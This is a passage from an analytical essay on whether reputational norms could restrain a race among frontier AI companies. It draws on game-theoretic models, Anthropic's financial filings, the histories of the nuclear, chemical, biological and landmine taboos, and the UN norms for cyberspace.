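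Yet people often chose the unsafe option even at 90 per cent, about as often as at 60 per cent. Their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, and players who had fallen behind also took more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their main hypotheses had failed, and the players were not running companies. If executives react similarly, though, reassuring them that rivals are holding back may do more for safety than warning them again about the danger. Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, but some lost track of the race even though they could recite the rules, so we can infer little about strategy from their choices.

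### Can profit-seeking companies slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing at any time. Further progress by the leader risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profits from progress, each firm races whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other does too, so they face a coordination problem. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. When they find out only after a long delay,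 or doubt each other's rationality, they may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a company that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival goes ahead anyway. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the company's decision. The two models differ on whether a rival would respond to restraint, and the effectiveness of reputational norms depends on the answer.

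In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up and slow down as often as they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. They study when firms will choose pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety research can keep up.

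Suppose that safety research moves at half of full speed, that each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5. If only one races, its profits grow faster by 1. Lasting cooperation on pacing fails if the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, is below 0.5, because even joint racing is then worth the risk. Above 1, racing regardless of the state of safety is no longer an equilibrium, since a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either pacing or racing can be an equilibrium. A norm can help most in this range, because both firms would prefer pacing, and which outcome they get depends on what they expect of each other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing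 easier to sustain, as would any concern for the public, since the firms here care only about their own profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can develop a model internally for months before rivals see it. If it races in secret for six months while safety research moves at half speed, it builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and its rivals can't undo that by racing afterwards. In the middle range of risk, pacing breaks down if rivals take too long to find out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company, could shorten this delay. Information about capabilities makes this race safer because firms here can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse. Governments would face a similar problem with secrecy. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that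 computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to break away.

### How much of the racing is about the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long three companies would take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and how likely a catastrophe would be. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

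If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partway, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. If every company raises safety research to a quarter of its computing power but speed isn't limited, the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

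Companies in the model race mainly because each wants the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the extra risk that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the contest's share is averaged over both orders of removal, it is 65 per cent. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, then set the contest strong enough to make companies race that fast.

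Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they also find that an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. If several companies can prosper, or if they agree to share exceptional profits, T is closer to R and restraint is easier to sustain.

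### What a frontier company has riding on speed

Anthropic's IPO filing gives an idea of the sums involved. The company took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and made a net loss of $23.3 billion (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Its net losses overstate how much cash it is using up, because an accounting charge made up $94 billion of the $104 billion lost over nine months. But it also made an operating loss, and its growth slowed (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

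Anthropic's spending commitments are more striking than its losses. AP reports that the company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. At last quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. That is less than the next twelve months' commitments and about a thirteenth of the total, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to pay.

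In the repeated game, commitments like these lower R because the company must pay the bills whether or not it slows down. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T and P stay the same, d must be at least 0.75 even when companies see every defection. The company in the earlier example, whose d had fallen to 0.72, would now race.

Only a few months separate the leading companies, which raises the payoff from racing (T). A company might take the lead by skipping a few months of safety work, or lose it by doing that work. The narrow gap also means that a reputational sanction has to act fast, because a company that loses customers a year later may already have won.

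If a rushed release raised revenue by a tenth for one quarter, a company of Anthropic's size would gain $1.7 billion. Under the one-off inequality, with a one-in-four chance that anyone found out, the reputational loss L would have to reach $6.8 billion to offset that gain. A loss that large is conceivable if the company owes $70 billion within a year, because it would then depend heavily on the confidence of its customers and investors. Its commitments therefore raise L as well as the temptation to race. How readily customers and investors would desert a reckless company has to be estimated from evidence, because it can't be derived from a model.

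### What if safety pays?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the danger of a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, which would be unnecessary if safety were always profitable.

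If Amodei is right, a company that races alone loses recruits and customers to its careful rival, which lowers T, the payoff from defecting. Suppose T falls from 5 to 4. Even if companies see only a quarter of defections, d now has to be at least 0.67, so the company with a d of 0.72 shows restraint again.

That calculation assumes recruits and customers always know who is racing. If they too find out only a quarter of the time, T falls to an average of 4.75, and d has to be at least about 0.78. The company with a d of 0.72 then goes back to racing. Rewards for safety therefore work best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results, and do little to encourage security or discourage secret automated research.

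Rewards for safety could also help restraint begin. The formula for d shows only whether existing restraint will last. If everyone is already racing, a company considering slowing down alone has to compare P with what it would earn as the only careful company, and recruits or customers who favour careful companies raise those earnings. The difference may be small. In one numerical example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A reputational reward worth about 1.5 per cent of its earnings would make up the difference, but Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers for illustration, and a real company might give up far more.

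## What do the taboos on nuclear, chemical and other weapons show?

In the models above, restraint breaks down when the prize for cheating is large or when cheating is hard to see. Weapons are a hard test for norms of restraint, because breaking a norm in war can bring victory or survival. Governments and churches have long tried to stigmatise weapons. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, recall that a church council in 1139 forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians as "hateful to God". Armies went on using crossbows, but some later prohibitions did much better.

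### How the atomic bomb became a taboo weapon

In August 1945 the atomic bomb carried little stigma. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. Tannenwald describes two precedents that could have shaped the bomb's future. One was strategic bombing, which had already burned down much of Tokyo. The American air force saw the bomb as an addition to it. The other was poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but mostly not in the Second. American officials feared that comparison. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, tried to play down reports of radiation sickness from Japan.

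President Truman ordered the atomic bombings, but on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped further ones, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later refused to give the military custody of the bombs and put them under a civilian commission. In 1948 a UN commission classed atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons separately from other weapons, as "weapons of mass destruction". Tannenwald considers this kind of separation the first step in stigmatising anything. Death tolls alone don't explain the separation, since the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about as many people as the bomb on Hiroshima.

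She then traces four processes that turned the category into a taboo. Protest movements pressured governments. The Soviet Union, which was behind in the arms race, tried to discredit the weapon its rival relied on. Some leaders had moral objections. And each year without nuclear use, whatever the reason, made the next use harder to justify. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, governments began to take the taboo for granted and build it into treaties and military planning.

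The Soviet role in the nuclear taboo suggests that a norm's backers needn't be sincere. In 1950 some 500 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons that a communist-led organisation had started, while the Soviet government was building its own. American officials dismissed the campaign as propaganda, but they felt obliged to attend disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, and the talks helped to spread the idea that the weapons were illegitimate. An AI company that promotes a safety norm mainly to embarrass a competitor could strengthen the norm in the same way.

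### Did the taboo stop anyone from using the bomb?

States built roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads in the first seventy years of the nuclear age, and no one has used one in war since Nagasaki. Tannenwald looks at occasions when American leaders could have used the bomb and didn't, to find out whether the taboo was part of the reason.

The Korean War provides some of the best evidence that the taboo on atomic weapons restrained leaders. Truman recoiled from using them there, and his successor, Eisenhower, was annoyed by others' reluctance. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. They would have had no reason to destroy it if it weren't constraining them. But the United States also had other reasons for restraint. It wanted to keep its limited stock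 of bombs for a possible war in Europe, Korea had few suitable targets, and the British government was alarmed at the idea.

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though its opponent had none. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, since the Soviet Union and China might have responded on their ally's behalf, but the weapons' low usefulness explains more. Scientists who studied their possible use for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that they would achieve little against small forces dispersed in forest, and that American bases would be far better targets if the other side acquired nuclear weapons. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff work out what a nuclear attack on the Iraqi army would involve. He later wrote that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would have taken a considerable number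 of small nuclear weapons.

So in each case both the taboo and military calculation gave states reason not to use the weapon, and it is hard to say how much of their restraint was due to the taboo. The two aren't fully independent, either. Tannenwald notes that the American military built up conventional alternatives as the inhibition on nuclear use grew. Nuclear weapons now seem useless partly because planners who expected never to use them spent decades finding other ways to destroy the same targets.

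The nuclear taboo has probably kept governments from using the bomb when they wanted the modest advantage it offered. No government with nuclear weapons has yet had to choose between using them and being conquered, so the record doesn't show whether the taboo would hold in that situation.

### What Americans say they would do

The nuclear taboo seems weaker among the American public than the word "taboo" implies. In Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013), American participants read a news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Those who objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that would lead other countries to use nuclear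 weapons against the United States or its allies.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice Truman faced. Fewer Americans approve of the bombing of Hiroshima now than in 1945, but Japan has since become a close ally, and pollsters never asked people to choose between Japanese civilians and American soldiers. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample a story in which Iran attacks an American warship and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor, though the story didn't mention that. An American invasion stalls after 10,000 soldiers have died. The president can either push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

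The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results for the three versions of the bombing:

| Attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

The number of deaths is the same in the first two rows, so the gap between them, about 11 percentage points, roughly measures the aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Around 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear attack, whatever their own preference. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) describes another version, in which participants could also end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 per cent chose this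 deal, and 40 per cent still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon.

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the experiment and argued that the result came from forcing people to choose between two options. When they asked an open question instead, most people rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, over 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be targeted. The university also reports that people were much less willing to bomb the city if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics, and quotes Montgomery as saying that "norms matter when they are invoked."

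Both findings can be true because people hold the norm but it competes with other things they care about, and its influence depends on whether anyone brings it up. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) measured this competition by giving 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran story that put different numbers of soldiers at risk. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from about 14 per cent when the story mentioned no troop losses to 50 per cent when it put 40,000 soldiers at risk. More than a fifth of participants would have killed 100,000 or even 2 million people to save 100 soldiers.

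Allison and colleagues found a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons. They showed 1,046 Americans pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, varying the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. With the other features held equal, participants liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike had a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. Participants had a wider choice of weapons than in the earlier studies, and their adversary, unlike Iran in the earlier scenario, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

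Sagan and Valentino have since tested which arguments reduce support for nuclear use when people also hear the other side. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works, reports that the warning about precedent still reduced support after people heard counterarguments, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. This makes the public's attitude look more like a bargain with other countries than a taboo.

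Ordinary people don't decide whether to launch, so these experiments can't show that the taboo is weak among officials, where Tannenwald locates much of it. They do suggest that an American president who broke it in a bloody war would escape much of the reputational damage at home. They also give a reason to discount what people say about a norm when they don't have to give anything up for it, as when an AI executive endorses a safety norm in an interview without having to choose between it and the company's lead.

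### Nuclear testing: a halt without a treaty in force

Protests against fallout led to a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground. By the mid-1990s, states had carried out more than 2,000 tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, never have. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

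Even so, testing almost stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has tested openly, most recently in 2017. This is among the best records of any norm without enforcement, for two fairly clear reasons. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations can detect all but the smallest explosions, so a violator can expect exposure within hours. The established nuclear powers also had decades of test data and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, so testing had become much less valuable to them than to a newcomer.

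India had long complained that such bans preserved the lead of countries that already had the bomb. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the United States imposed economic sanctions on both, but it lifted most of them in 2001 because it wanted their help after the 11 September attacks. Neither country has tested since. Companies and countries that hadn't yet trained AI models above a certain size would raise the same objection to a norm against doing so.

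The halt is now less secure. In late 2025 the American and Russian governments both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. The UN's disarmament chief warned that even contemplating new tests was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the test ban treaty's anniversary, *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), noted that a 179th country had recently ratified it, but that the voluntary moratorium among the largest nuclear powers had come into question. However, *30 years later* (2026), published the same month by IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, described all the signatories as still compliant.

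The dispute is about very small nuclear tests, where the norm is hardest to monitor. Nobody could hide a large test, but a very small one might leave no clear seismic signal, and a government that suspects its rivals of such tests can cite that suspicion as a reason to resume testing. Because restraint depends on what each side believes about the other, a false accusation can do as much damage as a real breach.

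### Chemical weapons: the difference between condemnation and cost

Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that history, and not only the cruelty of gas, explains why people condemn it more than shrapnel or fire. Europeans already associated poison with treachery and the weak. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had such shells ready for war. Germany was a party to the agreement, but at Ypres in 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders, which allowed it to argue that the ban covered only shells. To win political support after the war, the American chemical industry exaggerated the power of gas and so helped make the public dread it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war, though not its manufacture.

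The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but didn't use them on the battlefield. Stigma was part of the reason, but so was fear of retaliation. Allison and colleagues cite a post-war study that concluded Hitler held back mainly because the Allies might have gassed Germany in return. Restraint was weaker where the victims couldn't retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and then against its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in 1988, killing thousands. The governments supporting Iraq against Iran did little in response.

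The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids possession as well as use and provides for inspections. Almost every state has joined. The civil war in Syria, which had stayed out, put the stigma to its most public test:

- **August 2013.** Rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and more than 1,400 by the American government's count. President Obama, who had called chemical weapons a "red line", threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed a deal under which Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.
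- **April 2017.** Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, although Syria had supposedly given up its stock. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase.
- **April 2018.** After a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites connected with the chemical programme.
- **April 2021.** The members of the Convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

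Condemnation was nearly universal, and even Syria's allies denied that the government was responsible rather than defend what it had done. By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, the norm was very strong. Yet President Assad suffered much less than the condemnation would suggest. Giving up the declared stockpile was a real loss, but he accepted it under the threat of bombing, not of lost esteem. The missile strikes did limited damage. Losing its vote in The Hague did Syria almost no harm, and the Arab League readmitted the country in 2023. Assad fell in December 2024 because rebels defeated his army.

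Meanwhile the attacks went on. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin have counted more than 300 during the war, nearly all by government forces and most of them with chlorine. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so Syria didn't have to hand it over, although using it as a weapon is just as illegal as using sarin. It also kills fewer people at a time. Each chlorine attack was a small enough violation to draw only a small reaction, as in Jindani and Young's account of how norms dilute.

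Attribution, or publicly establishing who carried out an act, was another weakness. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the team of UN and other investigators that had been naming the perpetrators. The members of the Convention later set up their own team, but it first named the Syrian air force only in 2020, for attacks three years earlier. An AI company under suspicion may well control most of the evidence, even if it has no ally that can veto an investigation.

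### Biological weapons: a norm against development that failed unseen

The prohibitions on nuclear and gas weapons at first covered only their use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, which makes it the closest precedent for a norm against reckless AI development. It had no provision for inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty documents. Around the time the Convention took effect, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly did civilian research on drugs and vaccines. Behind that front, and in military laboratories, the largest biological weapons programme in history employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons.

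In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible, and the matter stayed unresolved for more than a decade. Western governments had no firm knowledge of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Even then the British and American governments raised the subject mostly in private, because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while relations were improving. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

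The Soviet Union also had more to gain from breaking the norm because others kept it. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union could expect to have the only large biological arsenal. (The Convention did not cause the American decision, which came before it and rested partly on the judgement that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.) Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Without inspections, neither government could have reassured the other.

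Several features of this history would carry over to frontier AI. The forbidden work looked like legitimate work and used the same equipment, and an accident that should have exposed it had an innocent explanation that outsiders couldn't check. The secrecy lasted until an insider broke it. AI companies would find it harder to keep such a secret than Biopreparat did, because their employees can resign, move to a rival or talk to a journalist without fleeing the country. A breach should therefore come to light in less than sixteen years, but the AI race is so close that even sixteen months might be too late.

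### Landmines and cluster munitions: bans without the great powers

The land-mine treaty of 1997 has no enforcement body either, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed outside it. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Non-members' behavior is more informative, since they had promised nothing. Open international trade in anti-personnel mines practically ended. The United States stopped producing them in 1997, and apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan, its forces haven't used them since the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, early in the campaign against them. But Russia has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine.

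Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course after a 2008 treaty banned them, again without the largest military powers. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop. It was short of orders and blamed a political climate that had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Many European banks and pension funds had also ruled out investing in makers of cluster munitions. This is the closest case in this section to a reputational sanction working on a company, although cluster bombs were a small part of Textron's business and its main customer had largely stopped using them.

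The American government still had stocks of cluster shells, and in July 2023 it began sending them to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary ammunition. Allison and colleagues note that more Democrats came to support President Biden's decision than opposed it, while a majority of Republicans opposed it. With an ally in danger, people's views of the weapon seem to have depended a good deal on who was sending it.

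Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. On 18 March the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty as well. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armed forces needed to be free to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave the mine ban treaty too. The exits took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February 2026 for Poland. Ukraine, which can't legally withdraw while it is at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban treaty.

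These countries had kept their promises for years, and they left openly, giving the six months' notice that the treaty requires. But Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and staying in meant giving up little until the danger returned. The way the countries left also resembles a cascade in reverse. Four governments moved together, so none had to bear the criticism alone, and a fifth followed two weeks later. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and criticised the others, which suggests that they had a choice despite the threat. So far the five have faced no visible penalty, perhaps because the allies best placed to impose one share their fear of Russia.

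### Which conditions favour restraint?

The cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| | Usefulness to the holder | Visibility of a breach | Clarity of the line | Powerful backers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Low in most wars | Total | Very clear | Few at first, more later | Precise conventional weapons |
| Nuclear testing | Low for established powers | High, except for tiny tests | Clear, except for tiny tests | Yes, now wavering | Simulation |
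| Chemical use | Low against equipped troops, higher against civilians | High, but blame is disputed | Clear for sarin, blurred for chlorine | Yes | Conventional and nuclear weapons |
| Biological development | Uncertain | Very low | Blurred by vaccine research | Yes, one of them cheating | Nuclear weapons |
| Landmines | High on a long, threatened border | High | Clear | Britain and France, but not the largest powers | Imperfect |

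Five cases are too few to separate five factors, but usefulness and visibility seem to matter most. No norm in the table restrained a party that badly wanted the weapon and thought it could hide the breach or get away with it. Backing from great powers looks less important than one might expect. The nuclear taboo developed despite American opposition, and the mine ban took hold without the support of most great powers, while the biological ban failed even though all of them supported it.

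Frontier AI's usefulness makes it harder to restrain through a taboo. A nuclear weapon earns its owner no revenue, whereas a more capable model brings in revenue as soon as it is released and can speed up work on the next one. But a norm would usually forbid a reckless way of building the model, and some reckless practices are worth much less to a company than the model itself. Leaving model weights poorly protected saves money and inconvenience but exposes the company to theft, so it would sacrifice little by following a norm for better security, whereas following a norm for slower progress would be a very large sacrifice.

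Reckless AI development varies as much as weapons development in how easily outsiders can detect it. A missing safety report is as easy to spot as a large nuclear test, while unchecked automated research is closer to Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

The line between acceptable and reckless AI development is mostly unclear, but the history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope, because people drew the nuclear line deliberately. Officials and diplomats spent years persuading others that the smallest atomic shell belonged in the same category as the hydrogen bomb, not with the largest conventional bomb. AI companies and their critics could choose equally simple lines, such as no release without an outside test. Such a line would sometimes forbid something harmless, as the nuclear taboo does, and people would have to defend it anyway. A vaguer standard,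 such as "adequate safeguards", would leave room for borderline cases like chlorine under the chemical weapons taboo.

The American government is at present a doubtful backer of a norm against reckless AI development, because it wants its companies to move fast. The prospects for substitutes vary by practice, and there is none for being first. Cheaper and faster safety tests, however, would let a company keep the norm without falling far behind, as simulation did for countries that gave up nuclear testing.

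### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Most writing on these parallels concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal mainly with early attempts at control, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and safety regulation. Norms come up mostly as a fallback when states can't verify an agreement. The review included only works that drew these lessons explicitly, so it probably leans towards scholars who find the comparison useful. Even so, the same differences between AI and the nuclear case come up repeatedly in these works.

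A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare, physical and radioactive, whereas AI is software. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and several of the works propose controlling them, but chips are harder to detect. Controlling chips also becomes much less effective once someone has released a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the finished model for free, which has no parallel in nuclear history.

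Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. A bad reputation can hurt a company more than a state, because customers and staff can move to a rival more easily than citizens can leave a country. But companies may also be harder to restrain, because the nuclear taboo worked on a few officials who had no shareholders and no product to sell.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. Campaigners could stigmatise the bomb itself because it had hardly any peaceful use and its name alone aroused disgust. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for harmless things, so a stigma on all AI would be unfair and unlikely to last. Campaigners have to stigmatise particular practices instead, and people find these harder to picture and to hate.

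Baronchelli's worry about speed also applies here. According to Tannenwald, the nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to emerge and longer to settle, but the weapons' basic effect stayed the same throughout.

Some of the nuclear lessons that Hatz collects are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Companies that trail in AI may see a safety norm proposed by the leading companies in much the same way, even if the leaders are sincere. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear solution wouldn't work for AI is informative.

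For stigma, the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that AI has not yet caused a disaster like Hiroshima. Several of the works contrast the shared alarm after 1945 with today's disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Those who want a taboo on reckless AI development are trying to create one before a disaster happens. The main precedent for that is the Hague declaration of 1899 on gas shells, which held for sixteen years but broke down in the First World War, its first major test.

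## Have states kept the UN's norms for cyberspace?

Campaigners for a taboo on reckless AI development want to establish it before a disaster. States tried something similar with hacking when they agreed on norms for cyberspace through the UN. No cyberattack had yet caused a catastrophe, and many of the states were building up their own ability to attack. The norms create no legal obligations, and no UN body punishes states that ignore them.

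### Where the norms came from

In 1998 Russia proposed a binding treaty. It wanted to limit the military use of a technology in which the United States was far ahead, according to James Lewis, an American who was rapporteur for several rounds of the later talks (*UN Norms*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI). The proposal failed, and the UN instead convened "groups of governmental experts", small panels of officials from selected countries. The first panel, in 2004, ended without agreement, but in 2015 a group from twenty countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel all took part, so some of the world's most capable hacking powers helped write the norms. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the group's report.

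Three of the norms are prohibitions. A state should not:

- deliberately damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids or hospitals, through hacking that breaks international law, or knowingly support others who do;
- knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that unlawfully harm other states;
- harm another country's computer emergency response teams, which help the victims of attacks, or use its own teams to attack.

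The other eight norms describe what states should do, such as protecting their own infrastructure, helping victims who ask, and weighing all the relevant information before blaming anyone. The norms apply in peacetime, and the laws of war replace them in an armed conflict. None of the norms covers espionage, because the major powers refused to discuss it.

A later expert group broke up without agreement in 2017, and the UN then opened the talks to every member. The second of two "open-ended working groups" finished in July 2025. All 193 states reaffirmed the norms and agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. But as part of a compromise, their final report left out a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*.

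The Global Mechanism has spent most of 2026 on procedure. In March its members elected a chair from El Salvador but couldn't agree on an agenda. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) reports that Russia and Iran wanted the agenda to mention gaps in the law and possible new binding obligations, which the EU and others refused. In July the members adopted an agenda, and the chair confirmed the leaders of two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries defend it. Some states objected because they wanted the members to elect these leaders or appoint them by consensus. Delegates also discussed how AI helps attackers find weaknesses faster, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The UN's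 disarmament office, UNODA, has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December. The Mechanism takes decisions by consensus, so a state accused of breaking a norm can block any finding against it.

### Power cuts, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon

On the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. A year later, another attack left about a fifth of Kyiv without power for an hour. A clearer breach of the norm on infrastructure is hard to imagine. Russia had troops in eastern Ukraine at the time but denied it, so it could hardly claim that the laws of war applied instead.

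In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya disabled computers across Ukraine and spread worldwide. It halted work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack. The American government put the damage at $10 billion.

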